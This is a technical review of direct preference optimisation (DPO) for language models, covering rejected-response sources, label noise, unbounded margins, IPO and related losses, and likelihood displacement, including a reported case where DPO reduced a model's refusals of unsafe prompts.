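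In *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested how the source of rejected responses affects DPO. They trained Qwen2.5 student models of 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters to write code, first on correct answers from GPT-4o. They then ran DPO on 24,248 new prompts, each with another correct GPT-4o answer as the chosen response and a program that failed at least one test as the rejected one. For each student, only the source of the rejected programs changed.

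Smaller models' mistakes worked better than the student's own in all 18 combinations of student and smaller model. Many developers would use the student's own mistakes, assuming it most needs to unlearn them. For the 14-billion-parameter student, using rejected programs from a 3-billion-parameter model instead of the original 14-billion-parameter model raised the share of correct solutions by 3.1 percentage points. A similar experiment in maths gave a gain of 1.9 points. Generating the rejected programs with smaller models took 1% to 50% of the computation that a model of the student's size would have needed.

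When the two sources were mixed, the 14-billion-parameter student's score rose with the share of rejected programs that came from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, from 59.7% at zero to 63.3% at 100%.

Cai and colleagues then changed the rejected programs to see what made them useful:

- Random gibberish of the same length did little more than further SFT on the chosen answers, except for the 7-billion-parameter student, which gained somewhat more.
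- Real programs attached to the wrong prompts beat gibberish for every student, by up to 1.3 points.
- Programs with their tokens shuffled also beat gibberish, by up to 0.7 points.

Part of the benefit therefore comes from the rejected text looking like code, whatever the specific mistake.

Programs that the student was less likely to write also made better rejected responses. The researchers generated eight programs per prompt with one small model and selected either likely or unlikely ones, matching them for length and share of tests passed. The unlikely ones led to a score of 63.1%, compared with 61.9% for the likely ones.

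Their explanation is that a student's own mistakes are often near misses. Suppose the task is to return the largest number in a list. A program that returns the smallest number is wrong in the part that matters. But if a program fails only when every number is negative, most of its code is correct and also appears in the chosen answer, so lowering the program's probability also pushes down the probability of that shared code.

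The gibberish result limits this rule, since the student is even less likely to write gibberish than a small model's code. This agrees with the finding of Xiao and colleagues that the very worst responses work poorly as rejected responses. Cai and colleagues tested only tasks with checkable answers, and the best source of rejected responses varied with the student and the task, so they have no formula for how large the smaller model should be. But their results show that producing rejected responses need not take more compute as the student gets larger.

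### How data needs grow with the number of values

A model may have to learn many values from one preference dataset, from caution about risk to open-mindedness. In *Can DPO Learn Diverse Human Values?*, Im and Li (2024) derived what they call a theoretical scaling law, a formula for how many examples each value needs as the number of values grows. They presented the work at NeurIPS 2025.

They simplify DPO to make the mathematics tractable. The network turns each prompt into an embedding, which is a list of numbers, and training changes only the last layer, which turns the embedding into a one-token answer. Each value has two clusters of prompts, one of statements that fit the value and one of statements that go against it. For example, a risk-averse model should agree with a statement about preferring safe investments and disagree with one about enjoying big gambles. Within each cluster,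 the embeddings follow a narrow normal distribution. Different values correspond to directions at right angles to each other, and new prompts come from the same clusters as the training prompts.

With $K$ values and $Q$ training prompts in each cluster, the share of new pairs that the implicit reward ranks wrongly is at most

$$2KQ^2 e^{-Q/45}$$

To keep this limit below 5%, $Q$ must be about 880 for 10 values, 995 for 100 and 1,110 for 1,000. Because $Q$ grows roughly with the logarithm of $K$, going from 10 to 1,000 values takes only 26% more examples per value, but about 126 times as many in total.

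The formula gives a sufficient number of examples, but fewer may also be enough. It also holds only with a certain probability. With 10 values and 880 examples per cluster, the main theorem's lower bound on that probability is negative, so the theorem guarantees nothing. The bound becomes positive only above about 160,000 examples per cluster. The logarithmic growth is useful, but the specific numbers are not a guide to how much data to collect.

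Im and Li tested the theory by training Llama-3.1-8B on 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 personality traits or beliefs. The margin grew more slowly when there were more of them, as the theory predicts. In three models, the error on new statements rose almost linearly with the number of traits (R² between 0.95 and 0.99). Im and Li didn't vary the number of examples per trait, so these experiments don't test the logarithmic rule.

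The theory also leaves out disagreement between people. It assumes that each value has its own prompts and that no two people want opposite answers to the same question. When people do disagree, more data can't fix the problem, because the Bradley–Terry model gives each response only one score.

### What it would take to find a formula

No published formula predicts a DPO model's quality from its size and its data. Im and Li's formula covers ranking errors in a simplified network, and the square-root-of-log law for RLHF data comes from experiments that never trained a policy. A natural starting point would be the kind of formula that researchers use for pretraining. For $N$ parameters and $M$ preference pairs, it would be

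$$S(N,M) = S_{\max} - a\,N^{-p} - b\,M^{-q}$$

where $S$ is the quality of sampled responses, $S_{\max}$ is a ceiling, and the positive numbers $a$, $b$, $p$ and $q$ come from fitting the data. This form assumes that extra pairs help by the same amount at every model size. The Tülu 3 developers' decision to keep the extra WildChat pairs only for the larger model is a reason to test that assumption.

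The experiment would need at least five sizes of one model family and five dataset sizes, say from 16,000 to 256,000 pairs. Every pair should have its own prompt, and the same models should write the responses for every dataset. Each combination of model and dataset would need its own search over learning rate and β, with several random seeds. It would also need frequent checkpoints, so that the formula describes the best quality reached rather than the quality after a fixed number of steps. Early checkpoints from a long run can't replace runs on smaller datasets, because their learning rate has not finished falling.

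One judge should score all the models against the same opponents so that the scores are comparable across sizes. The researchers should then fit the formula without the results from the largest model and dataset, and use it to predict those results.

They would also have to decide whether to measure quality right after DPO or after the next stage of training. In both Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers follows DPO, and the Olmo 3 developers found that it improved the model more when it started from the DPO model than from the SFT model. The DPO model with the best scores may not be the best starting point for that stage.

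A well-funded laboratory could run such an experiment. A DPO run on the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model took about 165 hours of H100 GPU time. At a similar rate, training with five model sizes, five dataset sizes, nine settings and three seeds would take about 22,000 GPU-hours, less than three times what Mahadik and colleagues used.

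## Why the DPO loss never stops rewarding a larger margin

The DPO loss is itself one cause of overfitting. Annotators label most preference pairs only once, so the chosen response has a 100% win rate in the data for that pair. The loss falls as the model's predicted win rate approaches 100%, so a wider margin always lowers it. Several research groups have proved versions of this result and proposed remedies. It is less clear how much this harms ordinary training runs, which stop long before the loss reaches its minimum.

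### A single label looks like certainty

Suppose 70% of annotators would prefer response A to response B. Disagreement on this scale is common. *ROPO* (2024), a paper on noisy labels, cites studies that found 20% to 40% noise in preference data. The logistic function equals 70% when the gap between the implicit rewards, βm, is 0.85, so DPO should learn this gap. At β = 0.1, this gap is a margin of 8.5.

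If a hundred annotators labelled the pair, about 70 would choose A, and the average loss would be lowest at a gap of about 0.85. With one label that names A, the loss has no such minimum:

| Gap (βm) | Predicted preference for A | Loss on the single label | Average loss on new annotators' labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.85 | 70% | 0.36 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.007 | 1.51 |
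| 10 | 99.995% | 0.00005 | 3.00 |

Once the gap exceeds 0.85, the training loss keeps falling while the predictions get worse. The single label also has a 30% chance of favouring B, in which case the loss pushes the gap in the wrong direction without limit. A few more labels would only partly help, since three annotators would all agree 37% of the time, and the loss would then still push the gap without limit.

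The loss is lowest at an infinite margin for every β, so raising β doesn't create a stopping point. Under plain gradient descent on one pair whose margin can change freely, doubling β from 0.1 to 0.2 gets the predicted preference to 95% in a quarter of the steps, with a margin of 15 instead of 29. In both cases the margin then keeps growing, but ever more slowly, and reaching 99.5% takes about ten times as many steps as reaching 95%. β therefore affects where a run of fixed length ends up.

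### Log-odds have no upper limit

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, traced the problem to the way RLHF and DPO convert preferences into rewards. They wrote both methods as special cases of one objective:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\mu}\big[\Psi\big(P(y \succ y')\big)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

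Here μ is the distribution that supplies the responses for comparison, and Ψ is any function that never decreases as the chance of winning rises. If preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model, RLHF and DPO correspond to using the log-odds, Ψ(q) = log(q/(1 − q)). Raising a response's chance of winning from 50% to 60% adds 0.41 to the log-odds, but raising it from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3. At 100% the log-odds are infinite and no finite KL penalty can balance them, so the best policy gives the losing response a probability of zero.

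Their remedy, IPO, sets Ψ(q) = q, so that every percentage point counts equally and the reward can't exceed 1. For a dataset of labelled pairs this leads to a squared loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \left(m - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

The IPO loss is lowest at a margin of 1/(2β), which is 5 at β = 0.1, and rises beyond it, so β controls how far the final model is from the reference model. (The Pythia runs used a target of 1/β, which is the same loss with β on a different scale.) If responses A and B each start at 50% and A is always preferred, DPO's optimum gives A 100% at any β, while IPO's gives it 51% at β = 10, 62% at β = 1 and 99.3% at β = 0.1.

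The paper also tests small policies that choose among three responses, with no prompt and no language model. The data contained one label for each pair: A over B, B over C, and A over C. After 18,000 steps, DPO had put almost all the probability on A at every β tested. IPO stayed close to the uniform starting policy when β was large.

In another experiment, DPO removed a response, C, that had never won a comparison. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues expect this case to be more common in practice, because a small dataset will contain many responses that appear once and lose. The paper lists only comparisons between A and B for this experiment, and those can't change C's weight under either loss function, so the real data presumably included a comparison that C lost.

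IPO limits the error from a single label but doesn't remove it. If a pair has many labels and 70% of them favour A, the IPO loss at β = 0.1 is lowest at a margin of 2. If the pair has only one label, and it favours A, the loss is lowest at a margin of 5, which is 2.5 times as large as it should be but still finite.

IPO's fixed target has drawbacks too. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out that a policy can reach zero IPO loss and still be more likely to write the rejected response, if the reference model favoured that response by more than the target margin. Under IPO, extra evidence for a preference can also shrink its margin. If the labels rank B above A and C above B, IPO puts C two target margins above A. Adding a label that ranks C above A reduces the gap to 1.33 target margins, because the loss also pulls that pair towards a gap of one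 target margin. In the Pythia runs, IPO's win rate still fell as the policy drifted, though less for the largest model.

### Pairs that share no responses

Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, proved a result for datasets of any size that is similar to what the experiments with three responses showed. If no response appears in more than one pair and the policy can adjust the probability of each response separately, every margin in the dataset goes to infinity as the loss approaches its minimum, whatever the value of β.

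The first condition is realistic. In a dataset with one pair per prompt, like the Tülu 3 mixes, each pair is a separate problem. If each response has its own parameter, extra pairs for the same prompt give the loss a finite minimum only if their labels conflict, either because some prefer A to B and others B to A, or because the preferences form a cycle. UltraFeedback's labels never conflict because they all follow from one judge's scores, so the loss still has no finite minimum.

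Minimising the DPO loss only requires the probability of the rejected responses to fall to zero and the chosen responses to keep some, however little. The loss can therefore approach its minimum while nearly all the probability moves to responses outside the dataset, which is a separate way for DPO to fail.

Fisch and colleagues compare this to classic overfitting, since a policy with billions of parameters can fit each label individually. The second condition is less realistic, however, because a language model can't change one response's probability without affecting others. How much this limits overfitting depends on how similar the pairs are.

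### Softer labels and wrong labels

Label smoothing is a direct way to tell the loss that one label isn't certain. The developer picks a rate ε at which labels might be wrong and trains on a mixture of both orders:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{smooth}} = -(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(\beta m) - \varepsilon\log\sigma(-\beta m)$$

The loss is lowest at a gap of log((1 − ε)/ε), which is 2.2 for ε = 0.1 and 0.85 for ε = 0.3. Every pair gets the same target, even if annotators would agree almost unanimously on one and split evenly on another. Setting a separate target for each pair requires more information, such as the share of votes for each response. *ADPO* (Wang, 2025) gives the general form, in which training stops changing the gap once the predicted preference equals the share recorded in the label.

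Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, took a different approach, designed for labels that are simply wrong. If annotators' mistakes flip a known share ε of the labels at random, the following loss equals, on average, the DPO loss on the correct labels:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{robust}} = \frac{-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(\beta m) + \varepsilon\log\sigma(-\beta m)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

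The second term has the opposite sign from label smoothing, so the corrected loss pushes harder on every pair than DPO does. It adds ε/(1 − 2ε) to DPO's gradient weight σ(−βm), which is 0.125 for ε = 0.1 and 2 for ε = 0.4. This addition does not shrink as the margin grows. For a pair with one label, the corrected loss therefore has no lower limit, whereas DPO's loss levels off near zero. The correction relies on wrong labels cancelling out across many similar pairs.

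Chowdhury and colleagues tested the losses on the film-review task from the 2023 experiments. They took 10,000 pairs with clear differences in sentiment, flipped 40% of the labels at random, and trained GPT-2-large on the result. DPO trained on the unflipped labels reached an average reward of 0.99.

A simple calculation explains most of the results. Suppose all the pairs depend on one shared feature, positive sentiment, so the policy has only one gap to adjust. If 60% of the labels are right, each loss has its minimum at a different gap. The table assumes that every method used the same β and that label smoothing used the true ε of 0.4.

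| Loss | Best shared gap | Average reward after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing | 0.08 | 0.83 |
| IPO | 0.10 | 0.82 |
| DPO | 0.41 | 0.88 |
| SLiC | 1 | 0.90 |
| Noise-corrected DPO | no limit | 0.99 |

The losses that allow the largest gap did best. Label smoothing and IPO did worse than plain DPO, probably because they barely moved the policy. The task favoured large moves because more positive sentiment always earned more reward and the score didn't penalise drift. So the experiment is good evidence that the correction works when wrong labels hide a clear preference, but it doesn't test whether unlimited margins harm a policy.

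The ranking was the same on Anthropic's dialogue data with Llama-2-7B and an assumed ε of 0.1. DPO improved on the SFT model's win rate by 46%, the corrected loss by 51% and label smoothing by 39%. The correction can't recover the information lost to flipped labels. Chowdhury and colleagues prove in a simplified model that it needs roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs as DPO does with clean labels, which is 4 times as many at ε = 0.25 and 25 times at ε = 0.4.

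Newer methods estimate how reliable each label is. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) uses a loss that ignores a pair when its label has an estimated 50% chance of being wrong, and can reverse the direction of training when the estimate is higher. *RE-PO* also infers the probability that each label is correct. A single label contains no evidence about its own reliability, so these estimates have to use other pairs, the model's predictions or information about the annotators.

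### Why a reward model can soften the problem

A reward model in RLHF trains on the same logistic loss, so in theory a single label also pushes the scores of its two responses apart without limit. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that RLHF and DPO have the same optimum whenever the reward model's loss has a finite minimum, even if preferences don't fit the Bradley–Terry model. Without a finite minimum, a reward model trained to the limit would have infinite score gaps, and reinforcement learning would then eliminate the rejected responses, as DPO does.

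They argue that RLHF has an advantage because developers don't train reward models that far. Suppose training stops when the chosen response scores 1 point above the rejected one. The scores are then frozen, and the best policy at β = 0.1 has a margin of 10, however long reinforcement learning runs. At β = 0.5, the same scores give a margin of 2.

If a DPO run stops when the implicit reward gap between the chosen and rejected responses is 1, the log-ratio margin is 10 at β = 0.1, but further training widens both. RLHF's separate reward-modelling stage helps because it gives the policy a fixed target, though the reward gap in that target is moderate only if the reward model is underfitted.

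This protection fails if the reward model has memorised its labels, or if β is so small that even a modest score gap produces a huge margin. It doesn't correct wrong labels either. In the film-review experiment with 40% of labels flipped, PPO with an ordinary reward model reached a reward of 0.78, lower than DPO's 0.88. Label smoothing in the reward model raised PPO's reward to 0.87, although smoothing had hurt DPO on the same task. The noise correction raised PPO's reward to 0.94.

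### Copying the gaps from a reward model

Fisch and colleagues propose bringing the reward model back without reinforcement learning. They first train a reward model $r$ on the preference pairs, then train the policy to reproduce its score gaps:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{distil}} = \big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) - \beta m\big)^2$$

Here the margin *m* compares $y_1$ with $y_2$. The loss is lowest when the implicit reward gap equals the reward model's gap, so each pair has its own finite target. If the reward model scores the two responses almost equally, the target margin is small, whatever the pair's label. The pairs don't need labels at this stage, and the reward model can be larger than the policy. If the pairs cover every possible response, minimising this loss gives the same policy as RLHF with that reward model.

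The researchers tested the method on the TL;DR summarisation task, using a separate reward model both to label the pairs and to score the results. They built training sets of 30,000 pairs in which the longer summary won between 20% and 80% of the time. The separate reward model tended to score longer summaries higher, so the sets in which shorter ones usually won were misleading. When the longer summary won at most half the time, all three versions of distillation beat both DPO and IPO. In most of these cases, the best version used five reward models trained on subsets with different length biases. When longer summaries usually won, distilling from a single reward model worked best.

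Without a deliberate bias, the gains were small. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, the five-model version beat the SFT model 65.8% of the time, compared with 64.2% for DPO. Against DPO directly, it won 49.7% of the time and lost 46.9%.

Infinite margins alone can't explain this pattern. If they were ruining ordinary DPO runs, giving each pair a finite target should also have made a large difference on the helpfulness data. In the summarisation runs, the researchers used a validation set to select the policy for every method, which may have protected DPO from the worst effects of long training. They also tested a version of DPO with an added penalty on drift, which gives the loss a finite minimum without a reward model. This version did no better than the distillation methods, which suggests that the reward model's estimates mattered more than the limit itself.

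### Shared parameters and early stopping

The proofs apply to a policy that can treat each pair separately. Real policies share parameters across pairs, which can restore a finite minimum. Suppose 1,000 similar pairs all depend on one adjustable gap, and 700 of the labels point the same way. The loss is then lowest at a gap of 0.85, just as if 1,000 people had labelled a single pair. The gap grows without limit only if the model learns to tell the pairs apart and fits each label.

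Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, analysed DPO, IPO and SLiC in a simplified setting where training stops after a limited number of steps. As in their work on diverse values, prompts form two clusters of embeddings with opposite correct answers. A share ε of the training labels is wrong. If the clusters are far enough apart and training is short enough, the share of new pairs that the model ranks wrongly is, with high probability, at most

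$$c\,\exp\left(-\frac{d_e\,\gamma^2}{5(2+\gamma)}\right)$$

where $d_e$ is the number of dimensions in an embedding, γ measures how tightly the prompts cluster, and *c* is a constant. The noise rate ε doesn't appear in the formula. It only has to stay below a threshold, which approaches 50% as the number of examples grows. With 4,096 dimensions, as in Llama-3.1-8B, the exponential factor is about one in ten billion for γ = 0.25, but 0.37 for γ = 0.05. So the result promises near-perfect ranking for tightly clustered data and almost nothing for loosely clustered data.

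Im and Li then trained Llama-3.1-8B for two epochs on statements about personality traits, flipping between 0% and 50% of the labels. For a trait whose two kinds of statement had clearly different embeddings, accuracy on new statements began to fall only at high noise rates. For a less clearly separated trait, it began to fall at much lower rates. The same pattern appeared with IPO, even though its target margin is finite. The two kinds of statement had closer embeddings in a 3-billion-parameter Llama, which was less robust to noise.

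The experiments used short answers to simple questions and measured how well the implicit reward ranks those answers, not how well the model writes. But they show that a loss with no finite minimum can produce accurate rankings from noisy labels when training is brief and many pairs reflect the same underlying preference.

Early stopping limits the growth of individual margins too, as Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues acknowledge. The Pythia runs lasted only one epoch, so repeated labels can't have caused their decline. But margins could still have grown very large through features that many pairs share. If 99% of labels favour responses with a certain feature, the loss is lowest at a gap of 4.6. This gap is finite, but at β = 0.01 it corresponds to a margin of 460.

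## How DPO raises the probability of responses outside its data

The DPO loss compares only the chosen and rejected responses to a prompt, so both can become less likely while the margin between them grows. Because probabilities add up to 1, other responses must then become more likely, including ones that no annotator has judged. This can cause over-optimisation even when the loss has a finite minimum, and is separate from the infinite margins that single labels allow.

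### Many policies with the same loss

Rafailov and colleagues (2024) illustrate the problem with a prompt that has three possible responses. The data contain two conflicting labels, one preferring response 1 to response 2 and the other preferring response 2 to response 1. Response 3 never appears, so the data contain no information about it. If the reference model gives responses 1 and 2 equal probabilities, any policy that also gives them equal probabilities minimises the loss. The policy (0.5, 0.5, 0) therefore has the same loss, 0.69 per pair, as (0, 0, 1), which always writes response 3. (Strictly, the log-ratio is undefined for a response with zero probability, but a policy such as (0.001, 0.001, 0.998) has exactly this loss.)

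The KL penalty in RLHF would distinguish a policy that always writes response 3 from one that never does. If the reference model gives the three responses probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2%, the KL divergence from the reference model is 3.9 nats for the first policy and 0.02 for the second.

The same argument applies in general. A policy's log-ratios can be written as a list with one entry for every possible response to every prompt. The loss on a preference pair depends only on the difference between two entries, so lowering both by the same amount leaves it unchanged. The changes that preserve all of these differences form the *null space* of the data. It is enormous, because a dataset of 300,000 pairs covers at most 300,000 differences, while a single prompt has about $10^{94}$ possible responses of 20 tokens. Lowering the log-ratios of all of a prompt's labelled responses by the same amount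 frees probability, and the loss is the same whichever unlabelled responses receive it.

The shift works for any pair, whether or not its labels conflict. Rafailov and colleagues present conflicting labels as a way to meet the conditions of their proof, but the conflict only gives the loss a finite minimum, which makes the example easier to follow.

The argument shows which policies have the same loss, but not which of them training will reach. If each response had its own adjustable score, a gradient step on one pair would raise the chosen response's score, lower the rejected one's and leave the others unchanged, so the chosen response could only become more likely. When its probability falls in a real network, the cause must be that responses share parameters.

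### A decision tree with one preference pair

Rafailov and colleagues built a decision tree small enough to list every outcome, so they could see where the probability goes. The policy, a small recurrent network, makes three choices in a row with three options each time, giving 27 possible sequences. They trained it to imitate three of these sequences, then ran DPO, IPO or SLiC on a single preference pair made from two of them.

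With all three losses, at β = 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5, a substantial share of the probability moved to a few sequences outside the pair. IPO's finite target margin did not prevent this, since it also limits only the difference between two responses. In one DPO run the chosen sequence kept much of its probability, but repeated runs distributed the probability differently, as one would expect if many solutions have the same loss.

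The researchers deliberately chose the extreme case of a single pair. The experiment shows that the failure can occur without a large model or real text, but it doesn't show how severe the failure is with hundreds of thousands of pairs.

### Coverage

*Coverage* means how well the data include the responses a policy might produce. To measure it, *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) divides the policy's probability of a response by the probability under the model that generated the data, which it takes to be the reference model. If the reference model writes a response once in 1,000 attempts and the policy writes it half the time, the ratio is 500, and the data contain few examples of a response the policy often writes.

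*Global coverage* requires a limit on this ratio that holds for every possible policy. *Local coverage* requires a limit only for policies within a given KL divergence of the reference model.

Song and colleagues prove that DPO needs global coverage. Suppose the reference model produces only responses 1 and 2, and DPO has learned their rewards almost perfectly, with each estimate 0.01 too low. At β = 0.1, this error multiplies each response's probability by $e^{-0.1}$, or about 0.90. The two probabilities then add up to about 90%, and response 3 gets the other 10%. Because the reference model never produces response 3, the KL divergence is infinite and the RLHF objective for this policy is negative infinity. A similar proof covers IPO.

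RLHF needs only local coverage, provided that the learned reward always lies between −R and R. The policy that maximises the KL-penalised reward must score at least as well as the reference model, whose penalty is zero. Its average reward can exceed the reference model's by at most 2R, so its KL divergence from the reference model can't exceed 2R/β nats, however inaccurate the learned reward is on unfamiliar responses. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the limit is 20 nats.

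The contrast between RLHF and DPO is less sharp in practice. A language model gives every response some probability, so the KL divergence is always finite, although the ratio in DPO's guarantee can be extremely large. RLHF's guarantee can also be weak, because, as Song and colleagues acknowledge, a policy with a modest KL divergence can still have enormous ratios for some responses. They also assume a bounded reward for RLHF but not for DPO, arguing that developers routinely clip or normalise reward-model scores but have no equivalent for the implicit reward. The proof shows that a bad policy can have an accurate implicit reward on the reference model's responses, but it doesn't show that DPO usually finds such a policy.

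### When chosen responses become less likely

By 2024 several groups had noticed that chosen responses often lose probability during DPO. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, named this *likelihood displacement*. They call it benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

Earlier researchers had attributed the fall in the chosen answer's probability to long responses, large datasets or limited model capacity. To rule these out, Razin and colleagues trained models on one prompt at a time, with one-token answers. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say whether it agreed. The table gives the largest fall in the chosen answer's probability during DPO, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

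| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Probability of the chosen answer | Answers that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 99% to 3% | other spellings of Yes |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 98% to 39% | other spellings of Sure; Maybe, No, Never |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 65% to 44% | other spellings of No; Yes |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 85% to 1% | another spelling of No; Yes |

"Other spellings" differ only in capital letters or a leading space, so the fall from 99% to 3% was harmless. In the other three rows, some of the probability went to answers with a different or opposite meaning.

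A language model picks each token by turning the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden state, and comparing it with a similar list for each token in its vocabulary. The better the match, the more likely the token. DPO moves the hidden state in the direction of the chosen token's list minus the rejected token's list, so any token whose list points in that direction becomes more likely, even if it isn't in the pair.

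Suppose each list has just two numbers, one for disagreement and one for how ordinary the word is. No is (1, 1), Never is (1.5, 0) and Yes is (−1, 1). No minus Never is (−0.5, 1), so the disagreement cancels out and leaves a slight push towards agreement. A step of size 2 in this direction adds 3 to the score of Yes and 1 to that of No, and subtracts 1.5 from that of Never. If the model started at 85% No, 10% Yes and 5% Never, it ends at 53% No, 46% Yes and less than 1% Never. The margin between No and Never has grown by 2.5, which is the aim of DPO, but the model is now nearly five times as likely to answer Yes, the opposite of the preferred response.

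For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score. If $h_c$ is the sum of the hidden states over the chosen response and $h_r$ the sum over the rejected one, the score is

$$\langle h_c, h_r\rangle - \lVert h_c\rVert^2$$

where the angle brackets measure how well the two sums match. They took groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs from five points in the ranking by this score and ran DPO on each group separately. For every model, groups with higher scores lost more chosen-response probability, and in the lowest-scoring groups it rose. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict the fall.

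Displacement can also weaken safety training. Razin and colleagues had two chat models write pairs of responses to unsafe prompts, and labelled refusals as better than compliance. The models already refused most of the time, so more than 70% of the pairs contained two refusals. DPO then made refusals less likely overall. On the training prompts, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's from 80.5% to 54.8%, with similar falls on new prompts. Training on a model's own responses is therefore not enough to prevent displacement.

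This is a hard case because every prompt was unsafe and most of the pairs were nearly uninformative. Razin and colleagues point out that DPO has often improved general chat models, so much of the displacement in those models may be benign.

### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, offer another account of where the lost probability goes. They start with the downward push on the rejected response. Suppose a model is choosing among four tokens, and a training step lowers the probability of one. The table shows the result of one plain gradient step of size 1 on the tokens' scores.

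| Token | Before | After lowering D | After lowering A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 80% | 60% |
| B | 20% | 14% | 28% |
| C | 9% | 6% | 11% |
| D | 1% | 0.2% | 1.2% |

Lowering one token's probability raises the score of every other token in proportion to that other token's current probability, so the most likely token gets the largest boost. When the step lowers D, D loses less than 1 percentage point, but A gains 10, mostly from B and C. A chosen response that began with B would therefore become less likely. Ren and Sutherland call this the *squeezing effect*. It is worst when the rejected response is already unlikely, which is often the case when another model wrote the response. By contrast, lowering A, the most likely token, raises the other three.

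DPO also pushes the chosen response up. If both responses are single tokens and each token's score can change separately, the upward and downward pushes' effects on other tokens cancel exactly. In longer responses, the chosen and rejected tokens follow different text, so the effects don't have to cancel. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge that squeezing is more complicated in this case.

The researchers looked for this effect in Pythia and Qwen1.5 models of 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters, each trained on 5,000 pairs. For 500 prompts, they tracked the chosen and rejected responses, rephrasings of both, and unrelated sentences. All of these became less likely during DPO. But the total log-probability of the most likely next token at each position in the chosen response rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs. This was faster than the chosen responses' own rise during SFT, from −130 to −90. The policy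 was putting more probability on tokens that were already the most likely, which could explain why models sometimes repeat phrases after long DPO training. However, eight epochs is far more than usual, and the Pythia summarisation models got worse within one.

Later papers build on this account. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) finds the effect in models that process images and text. It attributes the effect to "easy negatives", which are rejected responses that the model already separates well from the chosen ones. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) traces it to errors that grow fastest in directions where the loss curves sharply, and proposes an optimiser that avoids such regions.

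Razin and colleagues' theory implies that the two responses in a pair shouldn't be too similar, while Ren and Sutherland's implies that the rejected response shouldn't be too unlikely. Cai and colleagues' coding experiments support parts of both. Smaller models' mistakes worked better than a student's own near misses, which is consistent with Razin and colleagues' theory. Gibberish worked poorly, which is consistent with the squeezing that Ren and Sutherland describe. But squeezing alone can't explain why the less likely real programs worked better.

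### How much of the fall is harmful

Some of the fall in the probability of chosen responses is expected, because the reference model has often learned to imitate those responses, and a policy that moves away from it tends to make them less likely. In the Pythia runs, quality rose at first even as the probability of chosen responses fell.

Song and colleagues object that the reference model often writes both responses in a pair, so its typical output isn't the same as the chosen responses. They give a different reason to expect a fall, which is that the best response may be missing from the data. Suppose three answers to a question contain one, two and three useful details, each detail is worth 1 point of reward, and the policy can learn only how much a detail is worth. Every labelled pair compares the one-detail answer with the two-detail answer. If each answer starts at 33% and β is 0.5,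 the ideal policy gives them 2%, 12% and 87%. The chosen answer has lost most of its probability to a better one that the policy never saw in training. (The example that Song and colleagues print gives the highest reward to a response already in the data, so the numbers here are different.)

They tested the idea with 100 artificial responses described by 16 shared features. The labelled pairs came from only 50 of these responses. Both DPO and reinforcement learning made the chosen responses less likely on average, but made the best response, which was not in the data, more likely. They then ran DPO on 500 responses with no shared features. The unlabelled responses still gained probability on average, but DPO could not distinguish the good ones from the bad. Shared parameters therefore cause both useful generalisation and displacement.

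Real models show a similar trade-off. *Towards Improved Preference Optimization Pipeline* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) measured the log-probability of held-out chosen responses and the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 at many training checkpoints. The win rate improved while the log-probability fell slightly, then declined as the log-probability fell further. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separates the downward push from the upward push and suggests that the downward push helps DPO generalise better than SFT.

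### Keeping the chosen response likely

The simplest remedy adds an SFT term to the loss, which rewards the policy directly for making the chosen response likely:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} - \alpha \log \pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)$$

The setting α controls the strength of the SFT term. In Razin and colleagues' safety experiment, this term prevented the fall in refusal rates. Ordinary DPO raised refusal rates by more than the SFT term did when they kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest similarity scores, after adjusting for length. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but the refusal rate fell again when they kept more.

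DPO-Positive, a method by Pal and colleagues, adds a penalty only when the chosen response is less likely than under the reference model. Chen and colleagues write its loss as

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta m - \lambda \max\left(0,\ \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}\right)\right)$$

In this form, with β = 0.1 and λ = 5, the rejected response's log-probability would have to fall by 51 nats to offset a 1-nat fall in the chosen response's. When Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with λ = 5, the chosen responses kept their probability throughout, but the models did worse than those trained with plain DPO. Stronger penalties also gave smaller margins.

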